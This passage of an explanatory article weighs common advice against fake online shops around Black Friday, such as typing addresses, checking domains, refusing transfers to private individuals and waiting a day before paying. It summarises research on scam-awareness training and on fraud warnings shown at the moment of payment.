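Mathur and colleagues found that many ordinary shops also pressure buyers, so the ministry's tip is more useful as a guide to how buyers should behave than as a way to tell whether a seller is fake.

Telling people to resist pressure is probably not enough. In *Mental States*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 Chinese fraud victims aged 18 to 25. Some said they were tired, distracted or short of time when they paid. Victims often skipped the payment app's general fraud warning because they thought it didn't apply to them. A shopper who believes the actor's offer is real may ignore the ministry's list of phrases for the same reason.

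Asking people to read an offer differently may not help either. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* compared people prompted to attend to a scam letter's exact details with people prompted to attend to its general meaning, and found no difference in their willingness to respond. But the experiment had no group without a prompt, so both kinds of reading might have helped equally.

Training in how to pay attention looks more promising. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a phishing study that compared two kinds of training. One taught people "if you see X, do Y" rules. The other taught them to consider the context and hold off judging suspicious messages. Only the second significantly reduced the number of people who responded to a phishing attempt.

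The simplest way for a shopper to apply this is to wait until the next day before paying. The delay weakens the effect of the countdown and leaves time to ask someone else. At worst, an honest shop's discount expires.

### Typing the address and checking the domain

On 18 November, nine days before Black Friday, Vitaly Fomin, head of information security analysis at the Russian IT company League of Digital Economy, warned buyers about deepfakes, according to RT. In these videos, bloggers and retail executives promise prize draws for expensive electronics or access to closed sales. The company's experts recommended three further precautions: typing the shop's address by hand, checking the domain before paying and never transferring money to a private individual.

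Typing the address works well against a copy of a known shop, because the buyer reaches the real site and can see whether the sale exists. The marketplace Ozon told CNews on 10 November that clone sites and "exclusive discounts" in well-known shops' names increase before Black Friday. Typing the address doesn't help if the shop's name is invented, because the buyer only returns to the same fake shop.

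Checking the domain has the same limit, and people are not good at it. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which participants looked less at the web address than at the logo and login field. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) found that highlighting the domain name was not enough to stop people clicking on phishing links.

Training had a larger effect. Across the studies in that review, it improved recognition of phishing websites by 1.68 times the typical spread of people's scores, compared with 0.68 for emails. The results varied widely between studies. The phishing websites were imitations of real sites, which a trained person can recognise by the wrong address.

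The rule against paying private individuals covers more kinds of fake shop. A buyer who follows it won't transfer money to a dropper, whatever the shop is called, but could still pay a front company by card. Vilnius police's *How to avoid unpleasant surprises when shopping online?* (2025) similarly tells buyers to avoid transfers to private accounts and not to pay in advance for suspiciously cheap goods. It also says the safest way to choose a present is to examine it in person.

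### From the video to the payment page

Suppose a Telegram channel shows a clip of a famous actor recommending an unknown shop. A washing machine costs 12,000 roubles instead of 40,000, "only today". The shop's site is three weeks old and promises delivery from abroad within a month. A buyer has several chances to stop:

1. **The video.** The actor's official page doesn't mention the shop. This is enough reason to leave, but a buyer who trusts the clip will follow the link.
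2. **The address.** Typing it by hand leads to the same site, and nothing is misspelt, because the shop copies nobody. The registration date shows that the site is only three weeks old.
3. **The reviews.** The shop's own page has hundreds. An independent platform has nine, all recent, and two of them praise a machine that has supposedly arrived already. A buyer who only looks at the average score sees five stars and continues. One who compares the dates stops.
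4. **The countdown.** The offer ends in an hour. A buyer who waits until the next day finds that the countdown has started again, so the deadline was false. Some real shops do this too.
5. **The payment page.** The shop refuses payment on receipt and asks for 12,000 roubles by phone number, to a private person. Both the ministry's advice on prepayment and Fomin's rule would stop the purchase.

If the shop took cards through a front company instead, Fomin's rule would no longer help, but the ministry's advice still would. The value of each check depends on the kind of seller:

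| Check | Copy of a known shop | Unknown shop that sends nothing | Seller who sends a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the address | Leads to the real shop | No help | No help |
| Look up the registration date | Often exposes it | Often exposes it | Often exposes it |
| Read independent reviews | May mislead, because they describe the real shop | Little help in the first weeks | Useful once parcels have arrived |
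| Refuse transfers to private individuals | Stops the transfer, but not card theft | Works unless the shop uses a front company | No help if a courier collects the money |
| Pay on receipt | Prevents a loss if the buyer enters no card details | Prevents the loss | Helps only if the buyer can inspect the goods first |
| Use a real protected payment service | Prevents the loss if the seller sends nothing | Prevents the loss | Helps if the buyer finds the fault before confirming |

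### Do tips and training work?

The experiment that came closest to testing a short list of tips like the ministry's took place in Kenya. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 people 12 text messages, eight scams and four genuine. After the first six messages, a random half of the people spent about a minute reading common advice, such as to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders and requests for a PIN.

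The tips raised the share of scams that people recognised by 8 percentage points, but lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 7 to 9 points. People became more suspicious and more confident, but not clearly better at telling scams from genuine messages. Better-educated participants and those who used more digital financial services seemed to benefit most. Paying participants for correct answers made little difference, so lack of effort probably does not explain the result.

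Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile for shoppers. Suppose a fake shop costs a buyer 45,000 roubles and a missed bargain costs 2,000. If tips made people recognise 8 percentage points more fake offers and reject 9 percentage points more honest ones, they would save money on average whenever more than about 5% of offers were fraudulent. That threshold comes from setting 0.08 × *p* × 45,000 equal to 0.09 × (1 − *p*) × 2,000, where *p* is the share of fraudulent offers. Honest shops would lose some sales.

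Practice in spotting scams seems to work better than reading about them. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to three groups. One group played a 15-minute game that showed them common scams and how each one manipulates people. Another watched awareness videos and read safety tips for about 10 minutes, and the third played an unrelated game. Everyone judged five fraudulent and five genuine situations before and after these activities.

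People who played the scam game improved most at recognising fraud, and the gain was still there 21 days later. Both trained groups at first became more suspicious of some genuine discounts and cashback offers, but this had faded by the follow-up. The researchers followed up with only the two trained groups, so they could not compare the later scores with those of untrained people. They had also developed the game themselves. Judging a simulated offer is also easier than resisting a real one.

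The effects of other training have faded faster. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an experiment in which interactive training improved people's ability to distinguish scams from legitimate messages by 5% to 15%, but the effect was gone after 10 days. In a 2021 US study, educational videos reduced people's willingness to put money into fraudulent investments by 44%. That effect weakened over six months, and a second round of training strengthened it.

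Black Friday fell exactly a month after the ministry's October warning, and some readers had probably forgotten the advice. Its frequent warnings may serve as reminders, but each describes a different scheme and helps only the people who see it. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), a study of fraud training for older adults, also describes a gap in the research, as most training in recognising warning signs has covered phishing and little has covered other online fraud.

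### Warnings at the moment of payment

Buyers don't have to remember a warning that appears during the transaction. The Behavioural Insights Team compared this kind of warning with advance training in an experiment with 2,010 Canadians, who each had $10,000 in simulated money to invest. They saw six offers on an imitation social media feed, three of them fraudulent. One group received training about scams beforehand, and another had a simulated browser plug-in that marked risky offers. Two comparison groups had no help. One saw ordinary scams, and the other saw versions enhanced with AI.

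The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* found that participants put 22% more money into AI-enhanced scams than into ordinary ones. Advance training reduced the amount invested in scams by 10%, and the plug-in reduced it by 31%. On these figures, trained people would still put about 10% more into AI-enhanced scams than people with neither training nor the plug-in put into ordinary ones (1.22 × 0.90 = 1.10). People using the plug-in would put in about 16% less (1.22 × 0.69 = 0.84).

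The participants risked no money of their own. A real plug-in would also have to recognise the fake shop first, which Google's warning system seldom did in the test by Bitaab and colleagues.

Wen and colleagues tested warnings on real payments in the Chinese app Alipay, whose operator, Ant Group, employed some of the researchers. When the app detected a possible fraud, most users saw the standard message, headed "Beware of Fraud", with a list of common schemes. A random group of 43,015 saw a warning that their transaction was very likely fraudulent and the money would be hard to recover. Another 153,470 saw a message that named a particular trick and included instructions to verify the order on the official platform before paying.

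Over two months, fraud followed about 0.24% of standard warnings, compared with 0.13% for the first new message and 0.17% for the second. The paper omits the percentage sign, but its statistical tests fit reading these figures as percentages. The new messages therefore reduced fraud by about 46% and 29%, respectively.

The two messages also put off more honest customers. The share of warnings after which users went ahead with a safe payment fell from 94.6% to 90.4% with the first message and 90.9% with the second. Per 10,000 warnings, the first message prevented about 11 frauds and interrupted about 420 additional safe payments, or 38 for each fraud prevented. The researchers considered this commercially acceptable. Some of those customers may have paid later.

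Russian banks already have to warn customers about suspicious transfers, and the Alipay results suggest that the wording matters. Someone who thinks they are buying a washing machine can easily dismiss "Beware of fraud." A bank could instead ask whether the customer is paying a private person for goods that have not arrived, and suggest paying on receipt. But a bank often can't tell that a transfer is a purchase.
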